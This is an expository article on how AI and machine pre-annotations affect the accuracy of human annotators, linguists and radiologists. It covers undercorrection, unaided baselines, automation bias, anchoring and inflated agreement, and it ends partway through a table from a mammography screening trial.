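# How machine suggestions affect the accuracy of human annotators and reviewers

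## What machine suggestions are and how their effect on reviewers is measured

A machine suggestion is a label, mark or value that a program proposes and a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Data-labelling teams usually call it a pre-annotation. For example, in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. One screen showed a table with the text "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers indirect emissions such as those from business travel. Workers could confirm the figure or mark it as wrong, and some also had to type the right one.

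A worker who reads the table without a suggestion has to find the right row and year and copy the number. When checking the suggested 533, it is tempting to scan the table for that number and stop once it turns up, even though it may belong to another year or category.

Teams use suggestions mostly because they save time and money. According to Beck and colleagues, labelling that once took weeks can take days. Teams also use them for consistency, since annotators who start from the same program's output will tend to follow the same conventions.

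Many of the labels become training data for the next AI system, so an error that a reviewer misses can reappear in that system's suggestions. Others become test sets, collections of items with known answers on which developers score their systems. Developers also use ratings of chatbot answers to train, evaluate and monitor AI models, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that unreliable ratings can reward answers that only look good. People also review machine output every day outside organised labelling projects, sometimes badly. Radiologists review scans that software has flagged, and judges consider risk scores that software has calculated. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made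 up.

### Four possible outcomes

A suggestion is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | The suggestion is right | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Right answer kept | Undercorrection |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Overcorrection | Error caught |

Right and wrong here mean agreement with a gold label, the answer that the researchers treat as correct, which usually comes from experts or from several independent judgements. Beck and colleagues define the two kinds of mistake as rates within a column:

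- Undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ all wrong suggestions
- Overcorrection = right suggestions rejected ÷ all right suggestions

Suppose a program is right on 80 of 100 items, and a reviewer rejects 4 of the 80 right suggestions and accepts 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Overcorrection is 5% (4/80), undercorrection is 40% (8/20), and the reviewer handles 76 + 12 = 88 items correctly. The number of bad labels that undercorrection leaves depends on how many suggestions were wrong. If the program had been wrong on only 5 items, the same 40% rate would have left 2 bad labels instead of 8.

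The table can also slightly overstate the accuracy of the final labels in tasks with more than two possible answers. It counts catching an error as a success, but a reviewer who sees that 533 is wrong may type another wrong number.

The rate at which people accept suggestions is, on its own, a nearly useless measure of how well they review. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) models accuracy as a function of the share of recommendations that people follow, and shows that the range of possible accuracies is widest when that share equals the machine's own accuracy. Suppose a program answers two thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer accepts two thirds of its answers. At that same acceptance rate, the reviewer's accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong answers and 33% if they reject only right ones.

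### Why over-reliance needs an unaided baseline

If the reviewer accepts the 533 and it is wrong, the suggestion may not have caused the mistake. The table may be confusing, and the same person might have written down 533, or another wrong number, without the suggestion.

Measuring the effect of suggestions requires an unaided baseline, which is the accuracy of comparable people on the same items when they see no suggestion. Suppose reviewers accept 40% of the wrong suggestions. If people working alone get 45% of those items wrong, the suggestions did no harm and may have helped a little. If people working alone get 5% of them wrong, the suggestions lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points. Undercorrection is 40% in both cases. Over-reliance, in the causal sense, is a fall in accuracy below the unaided baseline on items where the suggestion is wrong. Under-reliance is the failure to use a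 suggestion that is right.

Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the common definition of over-reliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating to the system when one should not. This definition leaves out what the person would have done alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measure reliance on AI advice and found the field split between several views of what to count. Readers therefore have to check whether a reported "over-reliance rate" is actually a rate of undercorrection.

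One of the two main ways to get a baseline is to ask each person for an answer, then show the machine's suggestion and let them change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer to follow wrong advice. If the first answer already matches the advice, researchers can't infer anything about reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes how to calculate how often people switched when they started out wrong and the machine was right, and how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the machine was wrong.

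This method is useful because it shows each person's own answer, but it also changes the behavior being studied. According to earlier work that Jain and colleagues cite, committing to an answer before seeing the advice can reduce over-reliance. The method also loses most of the time that suggestions are supposed to save, so ordinary annotation teams have little reason to use it. Yet 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a multi-step design of this general kind, while only 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). Results from the multi-step designs may well understate the effect of suggestions that are visible from the start.

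The other way is to compare separate groups, one with suggestions and one without. This keeps the normal workflow but measures only average effects. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that an aid can reduce some people's errors on some cases while increasing other people's errors on other cases, and the two effects can roughly cancel in the average.

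Even well-measured over-reliance does not prove that a reviewer was lazy. If a program is right 95% of the time and a quick check tells the reviewer very little, accepting every suggestion may be sensible, even though some will be wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the probability that people follow a recommendation from their difficulty in telling good recommendations from bad, and compares them with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests complacency, when the cause may be something else, such as the time and attention that frequent false alarms take up.

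### The arithmetic of gain and loss

Correct suggestions usually make reviewers more accurate and wrong ones usually make them less accurate, so the net effect depends on how many there are of each.

Call the machine's accuracy m, as a share between 0 and 1. Let g be the improvement over the unaided baseline on items with a right suggestion, and let l be the loss against the baseline on items with a wrong one. The first group makes up a share m of all items and the second a share 1 − m, so the change in overall accuracy is

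**net gain = m × g − (1 − m) × l**

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point, the machine accuracy at which suggestions neither help nor hurt:

**m = l ÷ (g + l)**

If right suggestions raise reviewers' accuracy by 8 percentage points and wrong ones lower it by 20, the machine must be right on about 71% of items (0.20 ÷ 0.28) for reviewers to break even. Reviewers gain 7.2 − 2.0 = 5.2 points if the machine is right on 90% of items and lose 3.2 points if it is right on 60%.

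The formula helps readers interpret experiments, because researchers often plant far more errors than a working system would make. Overall accuracy in such an experiment is a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use. The values of g and l are better guides, though imperfect ones, because readers can put them back into the formula with a realistic m. Reviewers who see an error once in two hundred items may check less carefully than reviewers who see one in every two, in which case l grows as m grows. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the machine's natural errors, which tend to fall on items that people find difficult too.

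A positive net gain shows only that people are more accurate with the machine than without it. To find out whether they are also more accurate than the machine alone, researchers compare their final accuracy with m. They use the term complementarity when people and the machine together are more accurate than either alone.

### Automation bias

The term "automation bias" comes from cockpit research. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and applied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". These are either omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the aid fails to flag it, or commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong prompt without checking it against the other evidence, or despite that evidence.

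Omission errors matter for annotation because leaving something unmarked is also a suggestion. If a program marks some areas of a scan as suspicious, it implies that the other areas are not.

Professional pilots have also acted on false automated warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots still shut the engine down, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

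That result has no baseline, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) set out to provide one in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. Of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, silent on 6 and misleading on 6. Skitka gives the average counts in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA.

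| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt: right responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 with no prompt: events missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 with a false prompt: prompts followed | 3.92 | No comparison possible |
| All 100: right responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the silent events, compared with 3% for students without it. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, since the unaided group's results show that the events were easy to notice. The 65% rate of following false prompts is weaker evidence, because the unaided students had no prompt to follow.

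Still, the group with the aid did better overall. It gained 12.7 points on the 88 good prompts. The unaided total only adds up if those students received full credit on the six false-prompt events, and on that scoring the aided group lost 51.5 points on the 12 bad events. The formula then gives 0.88 × 12.7 − 0.12 × 51.5 = 5.0, which is the difference between the two totals. The aid would have broken even at a machine accuracy of about 80%. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but by the counts in the NASA report, that is true for the silent events and not for the task as a whole.

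The aided students' score of 88.67 was clearly better than that of students working alone, but barely above the 88 events that the aid got right by itself. It is uncertain how far this result applies to annotation, because the students had to catch events in real time while steering, whereas an annotator looks at a single static item.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is people's tendency to adjust too little from an initial value, whatever its source, so that different starting points lead to different answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* by having people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 for people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 for those whose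 wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

Unlike the wheel, which was irrelevant, a machine suggestion usually carries some information, so moving toward it is often reasonable, and only moving too far is a bias. In most annotation experiments, anchoring and automation bias are also hard to tell apart. A reviewer who keeps a wrong 533 may have deferred to the computer, or may have been influenced by the first number they saw, whatever its source. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to show another group the same wrong value and present it as a colleague's guess. The distinction may not matter much for counting how many bad labels get through, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because a warning about the limits of AI would do little to reduce an effect that any number can have.

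### Why agreement can mislead

Many annotation projects have no gold labels to score against, so they measure quality by inter-annotator agreement, the rate at which independent annotators give the same label. This works as long as the annotators really are independent, because two people who make unrelated mistakes will seldom make the same one.

If two annotators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items (both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%). When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If both are instead given the same suggestions, also right on 80% of items, and accept all of them, they agree on every item but are still right on only 80%. Their agreement then no longer helps identify which labels to trust. The usual statistical correction for chance does not solve this, because it accounts for coincidental matches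 but not for matches that come from a common source.

Real annotators do not accept every suggestion, so the distortion is smaller in practice, but it is in the same direction. Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting high quality from pre-annotation often rely on agreement, which may overestimate quality for this reason. They add that errors in pre-annotated data tend to be systematic, while people working without pre-annotation make more random ones. A majority vote can cancel random errors, but it will confirm an error that most of the voters accepted from the same suggestion. Tversky and Kahneman made the general point in 1974 that redundant inputs lower the accuracy of a prediction while raising people's confidence in it.

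A second reviewer also offers limited protection against errors. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with two-person crews who shared one aid, and found no significant difference in either omission or commission errors.

The gold labels can have the same problem. If the experts who set them saw the machine's suggestions first, some of the machine's errors will count as correct answers, and reviewers who accepted those errors will be marked correct. A fair test needs gold labels from people who never saw the suggestions.

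## Linguists correcting machine-made grammatical annotation

Treebanks are collections of sentences in which someone has marked the grammar of every word. Language researchers need them, and developers use them to train and test grammar software. Building one from scratch is slow, so in many projects a program annotates the sentences first and a linguist corrects the result. A tagger gives each word a part of speech. A parser then links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and labels the relation between them, such as subject or object.

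Take "you need help", a fragment that Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) use in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* to illustrate their format.

| Word | Correct annotation | Machine suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| you | pronoun, subject of "need" | same |
| need | verb | same |
| help | noun, object of "need" | verb, complement of "need" |

The suggested relation for "help" would be right in "you need to help" but is wrong here, although the suggested head is right. Linguists therefore score parsers in two ways. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words with the right head, and the labelled attachment score is the share with both the right head and relation. The error on "help" would lower only the labelled score.

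The case for correcting machine output goes back to the Penn Treebank, a large English collection from 1993. Its builders found that tagging by hand took twice as long as correcting a tagger's output, and produced twice as much disagreement between annotators and about 50% more errors, as Fort and Sagot (2010) summarise in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*. More recently, in *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) corrected a parser's output for household inventories from medieval Marseille and retrained the parser after every batch of about 200 sentences. Time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes in the first round to 0.50 in the ninth.

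### Taggers of different quality

Fort and Sagot wanted to know how accurate a tagger must be for its suggestions to be useful. They trained the same program on between 10 and about 38,000 sentences, producing eight taggers with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators then worked on sentences from the Penn Treebank. Both knew linguistics well but had little experience with this set of tags.

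Speed depended little on which tagger made the suggestions. Without suggestions, the two annotators needed about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes for ten sentences. With the best tagger, both needed about 2.5. Only the worst of the eight taggers made correction significantly slower, so a tagger with 81.6% accuracy, trained on 50 sentences, saved about as much time as the best one. Fort and Sagot think this is because annotators have to read every sentence anyway, and fixing tags takes up most of the time only when a great many are wrong.

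In the accuracy test, each annotator tagged 50 sentences unaided and later corrected machine tags for the same sentences, half from the best tagger and half from the one that was 81.6% accurate.

| Source of suggestions | Annotator 1: unaided → aided | Annotator 2: unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|
| 96.4% tagger | 98.4% → 98.2% | 94.1% → 97.1% |
| 81.6% tagger | 98.1% → 95.8% | 94.6% → 95.2% |

The weaker annotator was more accurate with suggestions from either tagger, while the stronger one improved with neither and lost 2.3 points with the poor one. Someone who is already right 98% of the time can gain almost nothing from correct suggestions but lose a lot from wrong ones. Fort and Sagot thought the extra errors so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they concentrated better without suggestions, but they also felt that fully manual work left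 more room for oversights.

The errors also became more systematic. With the best tagger, the stronger annotator made about nine errors in 512 words, and four of them were past participles tagged as adjectives, a typical mistake of that tagger. Without suggestions, the same annotator's errors were more random. Chance-corrected agreement between the two annotators rose from 0.947 to 0.983 with the best tagger. Part of that rise was real improvement by the weaker annotator, but the stronger one had not become more accurate.

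Each accuracy figure is based on only two dozen sentences from one person, and the loss of 2.3 points amounts to about a dozen words. The annotators did the unaided round first, so memory and practice may have helped them in the second. The gold labels came from the Penn Treebank, whose makers had also corrected a tagger's output, and Fort and Sagot judged some of the stronger annotator's unaided work to be better than this reference. Since their taggers were trained on the same treebank, an annotator who accepted a suggestion may sometimes have been marked correct for repeating one of the treebank's mistakes.

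### Separating anchoring from ordinary disagreement

Competent linguists often annotate the same sentence differently, so a corrected parse that differs from one made from scratch does not by itself prove that the parser influenced the corrector.

Berzak and colleagues got around this problem by using two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which were about equally accurate but often produced different trees (full analyses of a sentence). If reviewers only disagree with each other in the ordinary way, the two parsers should score about equally against any set of corrected trees. If reviewers are biased toward the suggestions they see, each parser should score better against trees that started as its own output.

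The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The annotators were five students with two months of training and five months of experience annotating such essays. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned one student to annotate it from scratch, a second to review that annotation, a third to review Turbo's output and a fourth to review RBG's. Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotation they were correcting. They also had to delete a mark on every line they approved unchanged, which made it harder to approve a line by overlooking it.

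This produced three reference versions of every sentence. The table gives each parser's labelled attachment score against each version.

| Reference trees | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The parsers were practically tied when scored against trees that began as a person's annotation. Turbo led by 4.3 points on trees that began as its own output, and RBG led by 3.5 on trees that began as RBG's. A developer with only the Turbo-based trees would have concluded that Turbo was clearly the better parser. On average, a parser's apparent error rate fell by 36% when the reference came from its own corrected output, and the apparent error rate for tags fell by 49%. Language models can benefit in the same way, since crowdworkers' labels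 in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) matched a model's much more closely after the workers had seen its suggestions.

Each parser also scored about 2.5 points higher on trees corrected from the other parser's output than on the human-based ones. The two parsers were trained on the same treebank and shared some tendencies, so using a different parser's output to make the test trees reduces the inflation without removing it. In current work, Pizzorno's final parser had a labelled score of 92%, but the syntax in the test sentences had also started as parser output, so that figure may be somewhat high.

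The reviewers did not know where the annotations came from, so they were probably not deferring to a computer, unless they recognised typical machine mistakes. They more likely anchored on whatever analysis was already there.

Reviewers may have been right to follow the parser, so a higher parser score does not prove that the trees got worse. To test this, the fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, compared the versions of each sentence without knowing their sources. Where the human-based and Turbo-based trees disagreed about a word's head, the judges preferred the human-based version 64% of the time; the figure for RBG was 61%. If the versions had been equally good, both figures would have been close to 50%.

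The suggestions still did fairly little damage to the annotation, but they distorted the test of the parser considerably more. The human-based and Turbo-based trees disagreed about 444 heads in a sample of 6,979 words. If the judges were always right, the Turbo-based trees had about 124 more wrong heads than the human-based ones, or just under 2 per 100 words. Turbo's unlabelled score, which counts only heads, was 4.6 points higher on the Turbo-based trees than on the human-based ones.

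Most of the harm came from analyses that only one parser had proposed. When a reviewer had accepted one of these and the human-based tree differed, judges preferred the human-based tree in 74% to 85% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of annotation. When both parsers had proposed the same analysis, judges preferred the human-based tree in 52% to 58% of cases. Berzak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having people review only the parts on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch.

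The comparison of quality is flawed because two people, an annotator and a reviewer, had worked on each human-based tree, but only one had worked on each parser-based tree. The reviewers changed the head or relation of about 5% of words in the human annotations. The extra review may therefore account for some of the difference in quality, but it can't explain why each parser did best on its own trees.

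The researchers also measured how often people agree when no machine is involved. On 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, independent pairs of students agreed on 95.65% of tags, even after other students had reviewed both versions. Taggers had long scored above 97% against the Penn Treebank. They may match it better than careful people match each other because they have learned its conventions well. The treebank may also retain some tendencies of the tagger whose output its makers corrected.

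### Why Czech annotators lost no accuracy

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022) firmly favoured suggestions in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*. They ran an experiment to prepare for the annotation of two million words of Czech. Four annotators each worked on eight different texts of 1,250 words, correcting a parser's output for four and annotating the other four from scratch. For some texts, they also had automatic rules that flag impossible combinations, an existing annotation of the sentences' meaning, or both.

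Without the extra help, annotators had a labelled score of 95.0% when they corrected the parser's output and 94.5% when they started from scratch, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaged over all the texts, working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Chance-corrected agreement on labels was 0.99 with the parser and 0.96 without it.

The accuracy comparison comes from texts annotated without the automatic checks, so the checks cannot explain why this result looks so different from that of Berzak and colleagues. The checks alone made no significant difference in either condition. Combined with the annotation of meaning, they raised the labelled score by 1.6 points for people correcting the parser's output and by 2.3 points for people annotating from scratch.

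The quality of the parser is a more plausible reason. The Czech parser had a labelled score of about 91% on similar sentences and somewhat less on the texts in the experiment, while Turbo and RBG scored about 82%, so users of the Czech parser had far fewer wrong suggestions to catch. Current systems can be more accurate than human annotators. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and language models whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model was right 94.5% of the time, and the majority vote of the human annotators was right 86.2% of the time. With suggestions this accurate, most people would make fewer errors if they accepted everything. But although a better program makes fewer wrong suggestions, people may still accept just as large a share of the wrong ones.

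The two studies also differed in the amount of human work. In their Czech study, Mikulová and colleagues compared one person correcting a parser's output with one person annotating from scratch, whereas Berzak and colleagues gave the from-scratch version an additional review. The Czech comparison is more relevant to a project with a fixed budget.

The reference for each Czech text came from four annotations, two made from scratch and two corrected from the parser's output, and the people who set the guidelines settled the disagreements. If an annotator accepted a parser error, the two who had never seen the parser's output would usually have annotated the word differently, so the error would come up for discussion. This is much safer than building a reference from parser output alone, but the reference isn't fully independent because it drew on the same annotations that the researchers scored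 against it.

A medical experiment shows how much the choice of reference labels can matter. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in knee X-rays with and without an AI system. AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when they were scored against labels from the public collection that had also supplied the system's training data. The researchers then scored the students against a new panel of radiologists, using only the 27 of 50 images that the panel could classify clearly. The increase was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and no longer statistically significant, although significance is also harder to reach with fewer images.

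The Czech experiment was also too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. By a rough calculation from its reported margins of error, correcting the parser's output could have lowered accuracy on heads by about one point. Mikulová and colleagues also did not test whether their parser scored better against the trees that started as its own output. They accept that the parser influenced the annotators, and see this as a reason for the higher agreement. The two experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because a good parser can leave accuracy roughly unchanged and still make the annotations more like its own output.

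One precaution is to give annotators different suggestions. For *Pre-annotation Matters* (2025), Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff had two linguists correct tags and trees for Alsatian dialects. The researchers chose the suggestions at random from the outputs of several parsers and a language model, so that the linguists would not both start from the same mistakes. The linguists corrected more where the tool was worse. Even so, their tags ended up further from the final agreed version than their trees did, although tagging is the easier task. The researchers see this as a possible sign of over-reliance on tags that looked good enough. The evidence is weak, since the study used different agreement measures for tags and trees and had no group annotating from scratch. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels speaker attributes in several languages, goes further by hiding the model's output until annotators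 have made their own first judgement.

### When the suggestions stop

Grammatical annotation has detailed rules, and trained people agree on most words. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) studied a task on which experts agree much less. University students had written short explanations of how they diagnosed a fictional patient or identified the cause of a fictional pupil's behavioural problems. Experts in medicine and teaching marked the passages where the student proposed a hypothesis, obtained evidence, evaluated evidence or drew a conclusion. A mediocre model suggested annotations, and the experts accepted only a little over half of them.

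Three of the five medical experts and two of the four teaching experts received suggestions, while the others, the control group, never did. All nine experts had annotated earlier texts without help. Because the researchers could run the model on any text, even if no one saw its output, they could check how closely each group matched the model before, during and after the periods with suggestions. The table shows how much more closely the group with suggestions matched the model than the control group did, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

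| Period | Medicine | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Before any suggestions | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| During suggestions | +0.07 to +0.14 | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| After the first withdrawal | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| After the second withdrawal | +0.04 | 0.00 |

The suggestions moved experts in both fields toward the model. After the suggestions stopped, some of the shift remained in medicine, but it practically disappeared in teaching. The experiment included only nine experts, too few to explain the difference, and the evidence for a lasting effect is weak even in medicine. Just before the suggestions stopped for the second time, each expert's suggestions came from a personal model trained on that expert's earlier work. Measured against those personal models, the gap in medicine afterwards was −0.04.

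Schulz and colleagues call the bias negligible, largely because experts who saw suggestions agreed with experts who didn't about as well as experts without suggestions agreed with each other. They also found that suggestions saved time. Compared with their own earlier work, medical experts became 35% faster with suggestions and 21% faster without them, and experts in teaching became 20% and 11% faster, respectively. "Negligible" seems too strong. The shift was small compared with the experts' ordinary disagreement, but unlike much of that disagreement, it could survive a majority vote. The researchers also did not measure whether moving toward the model made the annotations better or worse.

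Psychologists have found clearer evidence of a lasting effect in larger groups of lay people. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave participants a simulated medical task and an AI system that made a systematic error. Participants made the same error and kept making it after the AI's help had ended.

In a follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings could prevent this. Participants classified fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, first 60 samples with AI suggestions and then 25 without. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but the first did more to reduce both the errors people accepted from the AI and the errors they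 carried over to the samples without suggestions. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the carry-over. But in a third experiment, people with AI help still made more errors than people who had worked without it.

These participants were new to an artificial task, and trained linguists with written guidelines may be harder to influence. All the annotators in the studies by Berzak and by Mikulová worked both with and without parser output. If the effect does extend to linguists, seeing parser output may also have influenced the from-scratch annotations that served as the baseline, and both studies may have underestimated how much the suggestions changed the annotations.

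## Radiologists shown wrong suggestions

Radiologists train for years to read scans, and their mistakes can lead to a missed cancer or a needless biopsy. If skill and high stakes protect people from wrong suggestions, they should protect radiologists.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly harmless to highly suspicious. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them. Twelve of the other 40 had a wrong suggestion. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

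| Readers | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. They still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. When the suggested category was right, all three groups chose a different one 18% to 20% of the time, so readers weren't simply copying.

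### How much of the gap is over-reliance

Inexperienced readers scored 60 points lower when the suggestion was wrong. Over-reliance can't account for all of this with any certainty, because the experiment had no unaided condition. It compared some mammograms that had right suggestions with other mammograms that had wrong ones, so the gap has three parts:

**gap = gain from right suggestions + loss from wrong suggestions + difference in difficulty**

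The estimated effect of the suggestions depends on how well readers working alone would have graded the mammograms with right suggestions and the 12 with wrong ones. If inexperienced readers would have graded 55% of each set correctly, right suggestions added about 25 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 35. If they would have graded only 30% of the 12 correctly, the wrong suggestions took away about 10 points. The wrong suggestions probably did considerable harm, since it is hard to believe that radiologists working alone would get only a fifth of any ordinary set of mammograms right, but the size of that harm is unknown.

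In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an abnormality. Participants first answered alone, which provided a baseline. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally the AI's verdict. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

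| Group and AI verdict | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

The AI's feedback changed the qualified radiographers' accuracy, even though they finished at about 65% whether the AI was right or wrong (last column). Before the feedback, they were 18 points less accurate on the examinations that the AI got right than on those it got wrong. The feedback raised their accuracy on the first group and lowered it on the second. Here the difference in difficulty between the groups hid the AI's influence, but in another set of cases it could just as easily exaggerate it.

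The numbers from this experiment are rough. Participants first judged single images but finally judged a whole examination, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing more images. The losses in accuracy when the verdicts were wrong were not statistically significant. More than 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone, which may partly explain why their unaided accuracy was so low.

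### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy directly, using errors that a commercial product had made instead of planted ones. Their ten readers worked for Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience.

Radiologists read 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, read them again with the software. Of the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the median share they caught fell from 71% to 39%. Because the same radiologists read the same images both times, this fall is much better evidence of over-reliance than a difference in accuracy between different cases would be.

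The software's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, median specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores beside the marks may have reassured readers. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on this case when reading alone, but only two did with the software.

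Readers may also have become less inclined to recall women in the second round for some other reason, which would both lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the design can't rule this out. Eye tracking somewhat supports the idea that the software made readers search less. On the cancers the software missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with it and 0.47 without it, a small change compared with the fall in sensitivity.

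### Accurate software without an average gain

Uncertain suggestions can also make radiologists less accurate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimates of how likely various diseases were. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their answers improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

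Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, the reverse of automation bias. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

Suppose a disease has a 50% probability before the scan is read, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to raise that to 75%, or odds of three to one. The AI also reports 75%. If the two had independent evidence, the odds would multiply to nine to one, a probability of 90%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, the probability should stay close to 75%. Giving the AI's estimate too little weight would, on its own, only reduce its benefit, whereas counting the same evidence twice can make radiologists' judgments worse than if they had never seen the estimate.

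These results suggest that it is best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Full automation would lose the benefit of patients' clinical histories, which made radiologists more accurate and which the AI did not use. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these diseases have no definitive test.

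Radiologists can also be sceptical of AI in actual screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm trial reported by DOTmed, software served as a third reader for about 55,000 women. Clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, although the AI identified cancer at a higher rate.

Scepticism about AI suggestions is useful when the AI is wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was 80.8% with the AI as first reader and 85.0% with a person, because the AI raised more false alarms.

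### Why suggestions can still help a screening programme

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. One group had standard double reading by radiologists without AI. In the other, AI software triaged the mammograms and supported the radiologists (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) collects the trial's results.

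| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

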